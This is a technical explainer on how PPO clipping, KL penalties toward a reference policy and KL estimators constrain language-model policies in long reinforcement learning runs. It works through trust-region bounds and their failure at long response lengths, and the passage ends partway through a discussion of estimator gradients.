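# Regularizers that hold only near the starting point in long reinforcement learning runs

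## How reinforcement learning keeps a language model near a starting point

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scorer rates the response, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage usually comes last, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The score never covers everything that people want from the model, so most training recipes also include a restraint that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. The usual restraints are clipping, a penalty on KL divergence, and approximations of these that take less compute. Many of them are accurate only near one particular model, which matters little in a short run but may matter a great deal in one that lasts thousands of steps.

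### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. As a probability distribution over responses, the model is called a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are its parameters. The *initial model* is the model at the start of the whole run.

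In each round of training, a recent copy of the policy, called the *rollout policy*, generates a batch of responses. A scorer gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. For mathematics or code, it can be a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. The trainer turns rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better a response or token did than expected for that prompt. It then takes one or more gradient steps, which change the parameters slightly to raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lower that of tokens with negative advantage. A new rollout policy then generates the next batch.

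Measuring the true expected reward of every candidate policy would take fresh samples from each. The optimizer works on a *surrogate objective* instead, which it computes from the rollout policy's samples: every token's advantage, multiplied by its *importance ratio*,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

the token's probability now divided by its probability when the rollout policy sampled it. The set of policies close enough to the rollout policy for this surrogate to be reliable is the *trust region*.

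*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO makes several passes of gradient steps over each batch and uses clipping to keep those passes from moving the policy too far from the one that generated the batch. A separate value network learns to predict future reward, and PPO measures advantages against its predictions. For a language model, this second network takes a lot of memory and compute because it is often about as large as the policy.

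Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value network. The rollout policy answers each prompt several times, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a problem are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

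### The penalty toward a reference policy

A run with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen model that is often, though not always, the initial model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and is zero only when they agree. The average here is over the policy's own samples, which is called reverse KL, so the penalty is large when the policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never give.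 Log-ratios add up over the tokens in a response, so 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens. A published figure may be per token or per response, so it is worth checking which.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made early use of this penalty in RLHF for language models. They trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Human labelers judged only the style, and the team relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The term also rewarded variety in the output and kept the policy within the range where the reward model could still be trusted.

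The last of these reasons became the main one. A reward model learns from samples of an earlier policy. In the standard setup described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both responses in each comparison come from the supervised model, so as the policy moves away from that model, it also moves away from the reward model's training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers tested the effect by training summarization policies with different values of $\beta$ and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgment. This is *over-optimization*, in which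 the measured reward keeps rising while the intended quality falls.

Early evidence suggested that a KL penalty at a usable strength may not preserve all of a model's existing abilities. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI team that trained InstructGPT applied a per-token penalty with $\beta = 0.02$ and still saw scores drop on public language benchmarks. To repair the drop, the team mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

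Nor does $\beta$ fix a distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to reach it. What $\beta$ does fix is the ideal end point. If the optimizer could search over all distributions, the penalized objective would have a single best policy,

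$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the reference policy with high-reward responses scaled up. A large $\beta$ barely changes it; a small one lets reward dominate.

### Clipping, read through for one token

PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens in a batch, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

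where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. The clip function leaves a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 alone and replaces anything outside by the nearer end of that interval.

Suppose a token has advantage +1 and probability 0.10 under the rollout policy. As training raises its probability to 0.12, the ratio and the objective both rise from 1 to 1.2. Above 0.12, the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one and stays at 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. If its probability had instead fallen to 0.06, the minimum would be the unclipped term, 0.6, and the gradient would still push the probability back up.

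For a token with advantage −1, the objective improves as the token's probability falls, until the ratio reaches 0.8. Below that, the objective stays at −0.8 and the gradient is again zero. If the ratio rises to 1.5, the objective is −1.5, unclipped, and the full gradient pushes the probability down. Whether the advantage is positive or negative, clipping still allows the gradient to correct moves that worsen the objective, but removes the reward for moving further in the direction that improves it. It does not pull back a ratio that has already passed the limit in that direction, and updates from other tokens can push the ratio further out because they change the same parameters.

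At the start of a batch, every ratio is 1 and the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. Clipping therefore has no effect if the trainer takes one gradient step per batch and the generation and training software compute identical probabilities. It matters when the trainer reuses a batch. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty. That penalty measured distance from the rollout policy, so these results don't apply to penalties toward a reference policy.

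### Two distances

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the rollout policy, which the trainer renews at every batch, while the reference penalty limits how far it moves from the reference policy, which may stay the same for the whole run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between RLHF, which freezes its anchor after supervised fine-tuning, and ordinary PPO, which updates its anchor at every iteration.

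Total drift, the distance from the initial model, therefore affects clipping and the KL penalty differently. Clipping starts over with each batch, so it works as well at batch 5,000 as at batch 5 if single updates stay small, but it doesn't limit total drift. The penalty does limit total drift, but the distance it has to measure keeps growing. If a trainer replaces the exact KL divergence with a formula accurate only near the reference policy, the policy moves further and further from the region where that formula holds. Some recipes replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy during the run (a *reference reset*), which shortens the distance again but means the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the initial model.

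Practice has been moving toward limiting drift from the sampling policy rather than from a fixed reference policy. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the GLM-5 and recent Kimi models trained without any penalty toward a reference policy. Lambert's own group found, for an agent that works in a computer terminal, that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on $\beta = 0$. Lambert identifies drift from the sampling policy as the most important failure in such runs, which have twenty or more turns per task and rollout policies that lag behind the trainer. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when a program computes the score, because there is no reward model to go stale, but it leaves no explicit limit on the total distance from the starting point.

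### What a local approximation is

A *local approximation* matches a quantity closely at one point and with growing error away from it. The standard way to build one is a Taylor expansion, which describes a smooth function near a point by its value there, its slope and its curvature. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting parameters and $\delta$ a small change. Expected reward generally has a slope at $\theta_0$, so it changes to first order:

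$$\mathbb{E}[r]_{\theta_0+\delta} \approx \mathbb{E}[r]_{\theta_0} + g^\top\delta,$$

with $g$ the gradient of the reward. KL divergence behaves differently. It is zero at $\delta = 0$ and cannot go below zero, so $\delta = 0$ is a minimum and the slope there vanishes. What remains is the curvature:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0+\delta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y)^\top\big].$$

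$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of parameter change alters the output probabilities. For a parameter step $\delta$, the leading term of the KL divergence is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$ in either direction, so the choice of direction matters little for small steps but can matter a lot later, once the parameters have moved further. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, also approximates the objective linearly and the limit on KL divergence quadratically.

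Halving a small step halves the gain in reward but quarters the KL divergence. The penalty therefore has zero gradient at the start of a run that begins at its reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. Maximizing the linear gain minus $\beta$ times the quadratic KL term gives the step $\delta = F^{-1}g/\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks, this step grows, and the reward gained stays proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Wang and colleagues report that in 2022 researchers at Anthropic found reward in their RLHF runs rising about linearly with the square root of KL divergence from the initial policy, which suggests that most of the training stayed in the region where these approximations hold.

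Outside that region, the quadratic formula can overestimate or underestimate the exact KL divergence. The table compares the two from two starting points, using a policy with two possible responses and one parameter, the log-odds of giving the good one. For this policy, $F = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the good response.

| Change in log-odds | Start at $p = 0.5$: exact | Quadratic | Start at $p = 0.01$: exact | Quadratic |
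|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.000053 | 0.000050 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.0097 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.603 | 2.0 | 0.993 | 0.079 |

The formula ends up overstating the distance more than threefold from an even start, and understating it more than twelvefold from a start where the good response is rare. The understatement is more worrying, because much of the purpose of reinforcement learning is to make rare good responses common. From the same rare start, the linear estimate of reward predicts that the good response will reach a probability of 0.05, but the actual probability is 0.36.

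### How long a long run is

A *step* here means one batch of responses and the updates made on it, although some reports count each gradient step separately. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or 500 steps, and a few hundred steps was typical for preference training at the time. A long run now takes thousands. Ziegler and colleagues had already run that many in 2019, using two million responses, which makes about 1,950 steps for the style tasks and 3,900 for summarization. But their style continuations were only 24 tokens long, while a reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens for one problem.

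The quadratic formula gives a rough idea of how small updates add up. In one of Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks, the first PPO update moved the policy by about 0.02 nats. If every update were that size and went in a direction unrelated to the others, the KL divergences would add, reaching 10 nats after 500 updates and 100 after 5,000. If the updates all pointed the same way, the total would grow with the square of their number and reach 5,000 nats after 500 updates, far outside the range where the formula is reliable. Real runs presumably fall somewhere in between, and the limit on each update does not determine where.

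## What the guarantees behind clipping promise and where they stop

Clipping replaces an older method that took more compute but came with a proof. The proof shows that a single update cannot lower expected reward if the new policy stays close enough to the rollout policy. For responses thousands of tokens long, the two policies would have to stay far closer than they do in practice, and clipping measures a different quantity from the one in the proof. The proof also uses a new rollout policy as its reference at each update, so it sets no useful limit on how far the policy can move over thousands of updates.

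### An exact formula for the gain

Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy, with no penalty subtracted, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Before token $t$, the policy has a context $c_t$: the prompt plus the tokens so far. Let $V(c_t)$ be the expected final reward if the rollout policy writes the rest. The advantage of a token is the change it makes to that expectation:

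$$A(c_t, y_t) = V(c_{t+1}) - V(c_t).$$

Add up the advantages along a finished response and the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the response's reward minus $V(x)$, the value of the bare prompt. This is true whichever policy wrote the response. Averaging over responses from the new policy therefore gives

$$\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi_{\text{rollout}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(c_t,y_t)\Big].$$

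This is the *performance difference identity*, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved for general decision problems in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The identity is exact, but its average runs over contexts that the new policy reaches, and the trainer only has samples from the rollout policy.

The surrogate objective gets around this by keeping the rollout policy's contexts. It uses the importance ratio $\rho_t$ to correct for the choice of the next token and ignores the effect of earlier changes on the context:

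$$L(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{rollout}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, A(c_t,y_t)\Big].$$

At the rollout policy, $L$ is zero and has the same gradient as the true reward $\eta$, so a small enough step that raises $L$ also raises $\eta$.

A two-decision example shows what happens with larger steps. Suppose a response should state its conclusion exactly once and has two places to do so. The rollout policy states it at each place independently with probability 0.3, so 42% of responses earn a reward of 1. Raising the probability at one place helps when the other is empty (70% of the time) and hurts otherwise (30%). The surrogate therefore predicts a gain of 0.4 in expected reward for each unit of probability added at either place, however large the increase.

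| New probability at each place | Gain predicted by the surrogate | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.48 | −0.24 |

The true reward peaks at 0.5 and then falls because more and more responses state the conclusion twice, while the prediction keeps rising in a straight line. If each probability moves by $d$, the error is exactly $2d^2$, so doubling the step quadruples the error.

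### TRPO's bound

Matching gradients don't determine how large a step is safe. Kakade and Langford derived a safe step size for one kind of update, in which the new policy acts like the old one with probability $1-\alpha$ and like some other policy with probability $\alpha$. The gain is proportional to $\alpha$, while the damage from changed contexts is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$, because the new policy must depart from the old one once to change the context and again to act badly in it. A small enough $\alpha$ therefore guarantees an improvement, though it may be tiny. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, each step's reward counts 1% less than the last. If the other policy's actions then have an average advantage of 0.1, on a scale where the best possible value is 1, Kakade and Langford's formula gives an $\alpha$ of 0.00025 and a guaranteed gain of 0.00125.

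Neural networks don't usually learn by mixing policies like this. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies by replacing $\alpha$ with a distance between them. Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-action distributions in any context, and $a$ the largest absolute advantage. Then

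$$\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi_{\text{rollout}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_\theta) - \frac{4a\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d^2.$$

Since $d^2$ is never more than the largest KL divergence in any context, the bound also holds with that KL divergence in place of $d^2$. The right-hand side is zero if the policy does not change, so its maximum is at least zero, and the true expected reward rises by at least that maximum. Repeating this maximization from each new policy therefore never lowers expected reward.

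But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages up to 1, the coefficient is 39,600, so a predicted gain of 0.01 would offset the penalty only for a KL divergence up to 0.00000025. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that steps based on the theory would be very small. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence in every context, then replaced that with a limit on the average across contexts, which they called a heuristic. In their experiments, limiting the average worked about as well as limiting the maximum.

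Later theory partly justified the switch to average divergence. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived an improvement bound that penalizes average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a related bound to show that a step within an average-KL limit can lower performance by at most an amount that depends on the limit. This bounds the loss but doesn't guarantee improvement. PPO then replaced the KL limit with clipping, which is further from what the theory covers.

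### The bound at 4,096 tokens

Language-model training usually has no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$ and the coefficient above is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens, where length takes over the role of the discount factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, the derivation is short:

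1. In any context, let $g$ be the average advantage of the new policy's next token. Under the rollout policy this average is zero, so $g$ comes entirely from the shift in probabilities and is at most $2d$ in size.
2. Each earlier token gave the two policies a chance of at most $d$ to part ways. By position $t$, the contexts they reach differ by a total variation distance of at most $(t-1)d$.
3. Averaging $g$ over the wrong contexts therefore causes an error of at most $2 \times 2d \times (t-1)d$ at position $t$.
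4. Adding up the positions gives

$$\big|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi_{\text{rollout}}) - L(\pi_\theta)\big| \;\le\; 2T(T-1)\,d^2.$$

For the two-decision example, the bound is $4d^2$, twice the actual error. The extra factor of two comes from steps 1 and 3, which use the largest absolute value of a quantity where half its range would be enough. Using half the range makes the bound equal the error in this example, so the argument is not especially loose for short responses.

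The bound is too loose to be useful for long responses. Let $\kappa$ be the largest per-token KL divergence, averaged over the rollout policy's choices (the opposite direction from the usual reference penalty). Pinsker's inequality gives $d^2 \le \kappa/2$, so the error is at most $T(T-1)\kappa$. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates this bound for 4,096 tokens and a $\kappa$ of 0.0001 and gets 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1.

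They then found better bounds. The classical proof turns each token's divergence into a total variation distance and adds the distances up. KL divergences also add up along a response, so it is possible to add those first and convert only the total. The contexts at position $t$ then differ by at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\kappa/2}$, which grows with the square root of the position, and the final bound is

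$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,T^{3/2}\kappa$$

as long as $\kappa$ is no more than $2/T$. A further bound uses the KL divergence $K$ of the whole response as a single limit on context drift at every position. This gives $2T\sqrt{\kappa K}$, which grows only in proportion to length if $K$ stays fixed. The table lists the results at 4,096 tokens, and what the same formulas give at 32,768.

| Bound, with $\kappa = 0.0001$ | Extra assumption | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
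|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, $T^2$ | none | 1,677 | 107,371 |
| $T^{3/2}$ | none | 35.0 | 738 |
| $T$, from KL divergence | $K = 0.01$ | 8.2 | 65.5 |
| $T$, from total variation | per token 0.005, whole response 0.05 | 4.1 | 32.8 |

Much of the third bound's improvement over the second comes from the extra assumptions. A whole-response KL divergence of 0.01 means an average of 0.0000024 per token, about one fortieth of the maximum. If every token were at the maximum, $K$ would be 0.41 and the third bound would be 52, worse than the second.

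The guarantee is vacuous at these settings, although Li and colleagues describe it as the first "non-vacuous" guarantee of steady improvement for long responses. With an error bound of 4.1, the proof certifies an improvement only when the surrogate predicts a gain above 4.1, but no update can raise expected reward by more than 1. Halving every figure, as the repair above allows, still leaves a bound of 2.05. The assumptions behind the 4.1 also give a much stronger bound without any surrogate. If the two policies' distributions over whole responses are within a total variation distance of 0.05, expected reward cannot change by more than 0.05 in either direction. In the abstract on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues claim more modestly that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds", which is fair because 4.1 is about 400 times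 smaller than 1,677.

Setting the $T^{3/2}$ bound equal to 1 at 4,096 tokens gives a $\kappa$ of about 3 in a million. A formula from Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, translates this into probabilities. Moving a token's probability $p$ by a small amount $\Delta$ costs a KL divergence of at least

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

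With a limit of 3 in a million, a token with probability 0.5 can move to about 0.501. Clipping at 0.2 would let it move to 0.6. The bound at the 3-in-a-million limit is still 1, and certifying a predicted gain of 0.01 would take a limit a hundred times smaller.

Li and colleagues used much looser limits than these in their experiments. Their method, trust region masking, discards every response in which any token's KL divergence exceeds a threshold, and in the main runs they set the threshold at 0.05 for the worst token or 0.001 for the average. At a worst-token limit of 0.05 and 4,096 tokens, the $T^{3/2}$ bound exceeds 2,500 even after capping every distance at its maximum of 1, so the theorem doesn't explain why those runs were stable.

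Li and colleagues also acknowledge that discarding bad samples doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition, which requires the KL limit to hold in every context that the rollout policy could reach. If the limit holds, masking never discards anything, and if it is violated anywhere, the bound fails even with masking, because dropping a response from the loss doesn't change how far apart the two policies are. They suggest using the mask to check whether the condition is plausible and to keep extreme ratios out of the gradient. They also prove a version that doesn't need the condition, but it subtracts the share of discarded responses from the guaranteed gain. At the 70% acceptance rate that they suggest as a minimum for the check, this term alone reduces the guaranteed gain by 0.3.

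### Averages and worst tokens

All of these bounds contain a maximum over contexts, which sampling cannot measure. An average is easy to measure, but Li and colleagues prove that it cannot replace the maximum. Suppose the rollout policy reaches a context with probability $p$, and the KL divergence between the two policies is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The average over a whole response is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum remains 1.

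How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. In the proof's example, the change can't affect expected reward by more than $p$, because the new policy reaches the odd context as rarely as the old one. If the limit is meant to protect reward, the problem lies mostly in the method of proof. The problem is more serious if the limit is meant to preserve behaviour that rarely comes up, because a policy could completely change its answers to an unusual kind of request while barely raising the average KL divergence.

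Qi and colleagues offer a bound that relies on averages alone. It subtracts four times the expected sum of the token-level total variation distances from the predicted gain. The bound is tighter for long responses, as they say, but it can never guarantee an improvement. For rewards between −1 and 1, the surrogate's predicted gain is at most twice that sum, so the guaranteed gain is always zero or negative.

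*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits both the shift at each token and the running average over all tokens written so far. An early shift does more harm than a late one because it changes the context for every token that follows. In the paper's bound, the weight on a token's shift is therefore proportional to the number of tokens still to come, which is 4,095 for the first token of a 4,096-token response and 96 for the 4,000th. A uniform limit allows the maximum shift at every early token, despite their greater weight. Capping the running average multiplies the error bound by the ratio of the average limit to the per-token limit. If the average may be only a tenth of the per-token maximum, the bound falls from 1,677 to 168, but it still grows with $T(T-1)$.

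### What clipping measures

Even if the theoretical limits were practical, clipping would not enforce them. The link between the importance ratio and total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{rollout}}, \pi_\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{rollout}}}\big[\,|\rho_t - 1|\,\big],$$

where both sides refer to a single context. The distance is an average over every token that the rollout policy might have chosen. Clipping tests the one token it did choose, which Qi and colleagues describe as a noisy estimate from a single sample.

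The estimate goes wrong in a predictable way. Consider two tokens under a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2:

| Change in the token's probability | Importance ratio | Clip at 0.2 | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | passes | 0.19 |
| 0.00001 → 0.001 | 100 | fails | 0.00099 |

The change that passes moves about 190 times as much probability as the one that fails. Their KL divergences differ by nearly the same factor, 0.18 against 0.00094, if the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. Both values are above the 0.0001 in the worked example. If every token in a response could shift by 0.19, the classical error bound would exceed 1 at the fifth token.

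The first row is consistent with the formula, although the ratio of 0.81 accounts for only about 0.1 of the distance, or half. The other half comes from the alternatives, whose combined probability rose from 0.01 to 0.20. That is a ratio of 20, which would trigger the clip, but the rollout policy samples one of the alternatives only once in a hundred times, and the clip isn't triggered the other 99 times.

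The same flaw makes clipping too strict with rare tokens, because a fixed ratio limits each change in proportion to the old probability. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08, which a clip of 0.2 allows to rise by only 0.016. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would take a clip range of about 5, which would put no upper limit on a token with probability 0.8. Even the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio has no effect on tokens with probability above 0.83, since no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back updates that would make good rare tokens common, but it allows large drops in the probability of tokens the model was sure of.

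Even if clipping kept the ratio of every possible token between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance in each context could be as high as 0.1. At that distance, the classical bound passes 1 at the eighth token. So although clipping may well keep training stable on long responses, the proof behind TRPO does not explain why.

Qi and colleagues propose testing the change in probability directly. The simplest version compares the sampled token's old and new probabilities and, once the difference exceeds a threshold, blocks updates that would increase it. This handles both tokens in the table sensibly, but it still tests only sampled tokens and measures change from the rollout policy.

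### How small steps add up

Now suppose that every update does satisfy the theory, and expected reward never falls. Like clipping, the guarantee leaves total drift unlimited.

The quadratic formula only approximates how that drift accumulates, but it is exact at any distance for a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$ and a moving mean, where moving the mean by $m$ gives a KL divergence of $m^2/2\sigma^2$. A limit on the KL divergence $s$ of each update doesn't control the direction of the updates. After $N$ updates of size $s$, the KL divergence from the starting distribution is $N^2 s$ if they all move the mean in the same direction, $Ns$ on average if their directions are random, and at most $s$ if they alternate between left and right.

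The strict limit of 3 in a million per token permits about 0.012 nats per response of 4,096 tokens. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 updates of that size add up to roughly 59 nats if their directions are random and 293,000 if they all point the same way. This arithmetic assumes a normal distribution, which a language model isn't, and the larger number is an extreme case. But a reward that keeps favouring the same change, such as longer answers, pushes successive updates in similar directions.

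The total variation distance after many updates can't exceed the sum of the distances for each update, but this bound soon stops being useful. An update of 0.012 nats can move the distribution over whole responses by a total variation distance of up to 0.077, so the sum of these maximum distances passes 1 by the fourteenth update. The bound then rules out nothing, because the total variation distance between any two distributions is at most 1.

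The policy can drift even when clipping is inactive. Zhang and colleagues trained with a single update per batch, where the ratio is always 1, and the policy moved far from the initial model before training collapsed. Anyone who wants to prove that a trained behaviour survives reinforcement learning therefore needs to know the total drift. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) proves this kind of result for a model that has learned to abstain when its reasoning is unreliable. The proof assumes a limit on each step, but its conclusion depends on the total drift over the run, which was about 150 clipped updates in the Qwen3 experiments. The result is reassuring when the measured drift is small, but the clip range alone would not tell us the total drift for a run thirty times as long.

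The theorem also guarantees steady improvement only in $\eta$, which is whatever the scorer measures. If the scorer is a reward model, a run could raise $\eta$ at every update and still over-optimize the reward model.

### What weakens the guarantee late in a run

Even for a single update, the guarantee tends to weaken during training because reasoning models often write longer responses as they learn. At a fixed per-token distance, doubling the response length multiplies the classical error bound by four and the $T^{3/2}$ bound by about 2.8. To keep the classical bound constant, the per-token KL limit would have to fall to a quarter of its previous value.

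Tests that discard whole responses have a related problem. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training agents on data from slightly older policies, points out that statistics such as the product of all the ratios or the largest per-token KL divergence scale with response length. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit at random, about 66% of 4,096-token responses pass a worst-token test, but only 4% of 32,768-token ones do, so the trainer would learn mostly from short responses. *FlashREINFORCE* uses the average over the response instead, which removes most of the length effect but again lets a few badly shifted tokens go unnoticed among thousands of good ones.

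Stale data has a similar effect. Large systems often keep generating responses while the trainer updates the policy, so a response may come from a copy several updates old. If eight updates went in the same direction, the distance is up to eight times that of one update, and the classical bound is up to 64 times as large. *QUATRO* (2026) notes that out-of-range ratios become more frequent as the data gets older, and that high learning rates and repeated use of a batch cause the same kind of gap between the old and current policies. Clipping does not pull back a ratio that has already left the clip range if the advantage favours the move, so it has the least control over the stalest samples.

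The last source of error is present even when the data are fresh. Most systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs add numbers in different orders and at different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. Li and colleagues describe cases where a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. If the generating program has the lower figure, the ratio is about 900. Clipping does not limit that ratio for a token with negative advantage, so rounding error alone can produce a huge gradient.

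This mismatch sets a minimum for the distance in the bounds. A smaller learning rate shrinks the part that comes from training but not the part that comes from software. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch can also grow during a run, along with instability. Many open-source trainers hide it by recomputing the old probabilities with the training program before forming the ratio. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1, and clipping limits the distance from the recomputed distribution, which did not generate the data.

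## KL estimators used as training losses

Trainers can't compute the KL penalty toward a reference policy exactly, because it sums over every possible response, so they estimate it from sampled responses with one of three formulas called k1, k2 and k3. GRPO uses k3, which usually estimates the KL divergence well while the policy is near the reference. But training uses the penalty's gradient rather than its value, and k3's gradient is accurate only near the reference. Further away, the gradient is far too weak for responses that have become much more common and too strong for those that have become rare.

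### Three formulas for one quantity

For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let

$$u = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

be the policy-to-reference ratio. A ratio of 100 means that the policy gives this response 100 times as often as the reference policy would. The estimators are

$$k_1 = \log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = \log u + \tfrac1u - 1.$$

The average of k1 is exactly the KL divergence, but single values are noisy, and they are negative for any response that the policy gives less often than the reference does. k2 is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. k3 adds $1/u - 1$ to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is also never negative, because $\log u \ge 1 - 1/u$.

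Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, presented these formulas as ways to measure KL divergence, which in reinforcement learning is often just a diagnostic. Schulman tested them on two normal distributions of equal variance. When the true KL divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. k2's bias was only 0.2% there, but it was 25% when the true KL divergence was 0.5. At 0.5, k3 had no bias and the lowest standard deviation of the three. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator."

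That conclusion depends on the equal widths. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, repeated the test with a sampling distribution a fifth as wide as the reference, where the true KL was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. k3's variance is infinite here because $1/u$ is enormous in regions where samples almost never land. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so k3's variance stays finite as long as every token keeps some probability. But if the policy has narrowed during training, a milder form of the same problem remains, and k3 will usually understate the policy's drift.

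### Why the gradient can be wrong

Papers often justify k3 as a training loss by its quality as a measurement. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, credits its low variance and non-negativity with helping to stabilize training. These are properties of the value, and they don't settle what the gradient does. For any estimator $k$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big].$$

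The first term comes from the change in which responses the policy samples, and the second from the change in the formula's value for a given response. Most implementations compute only one of them:

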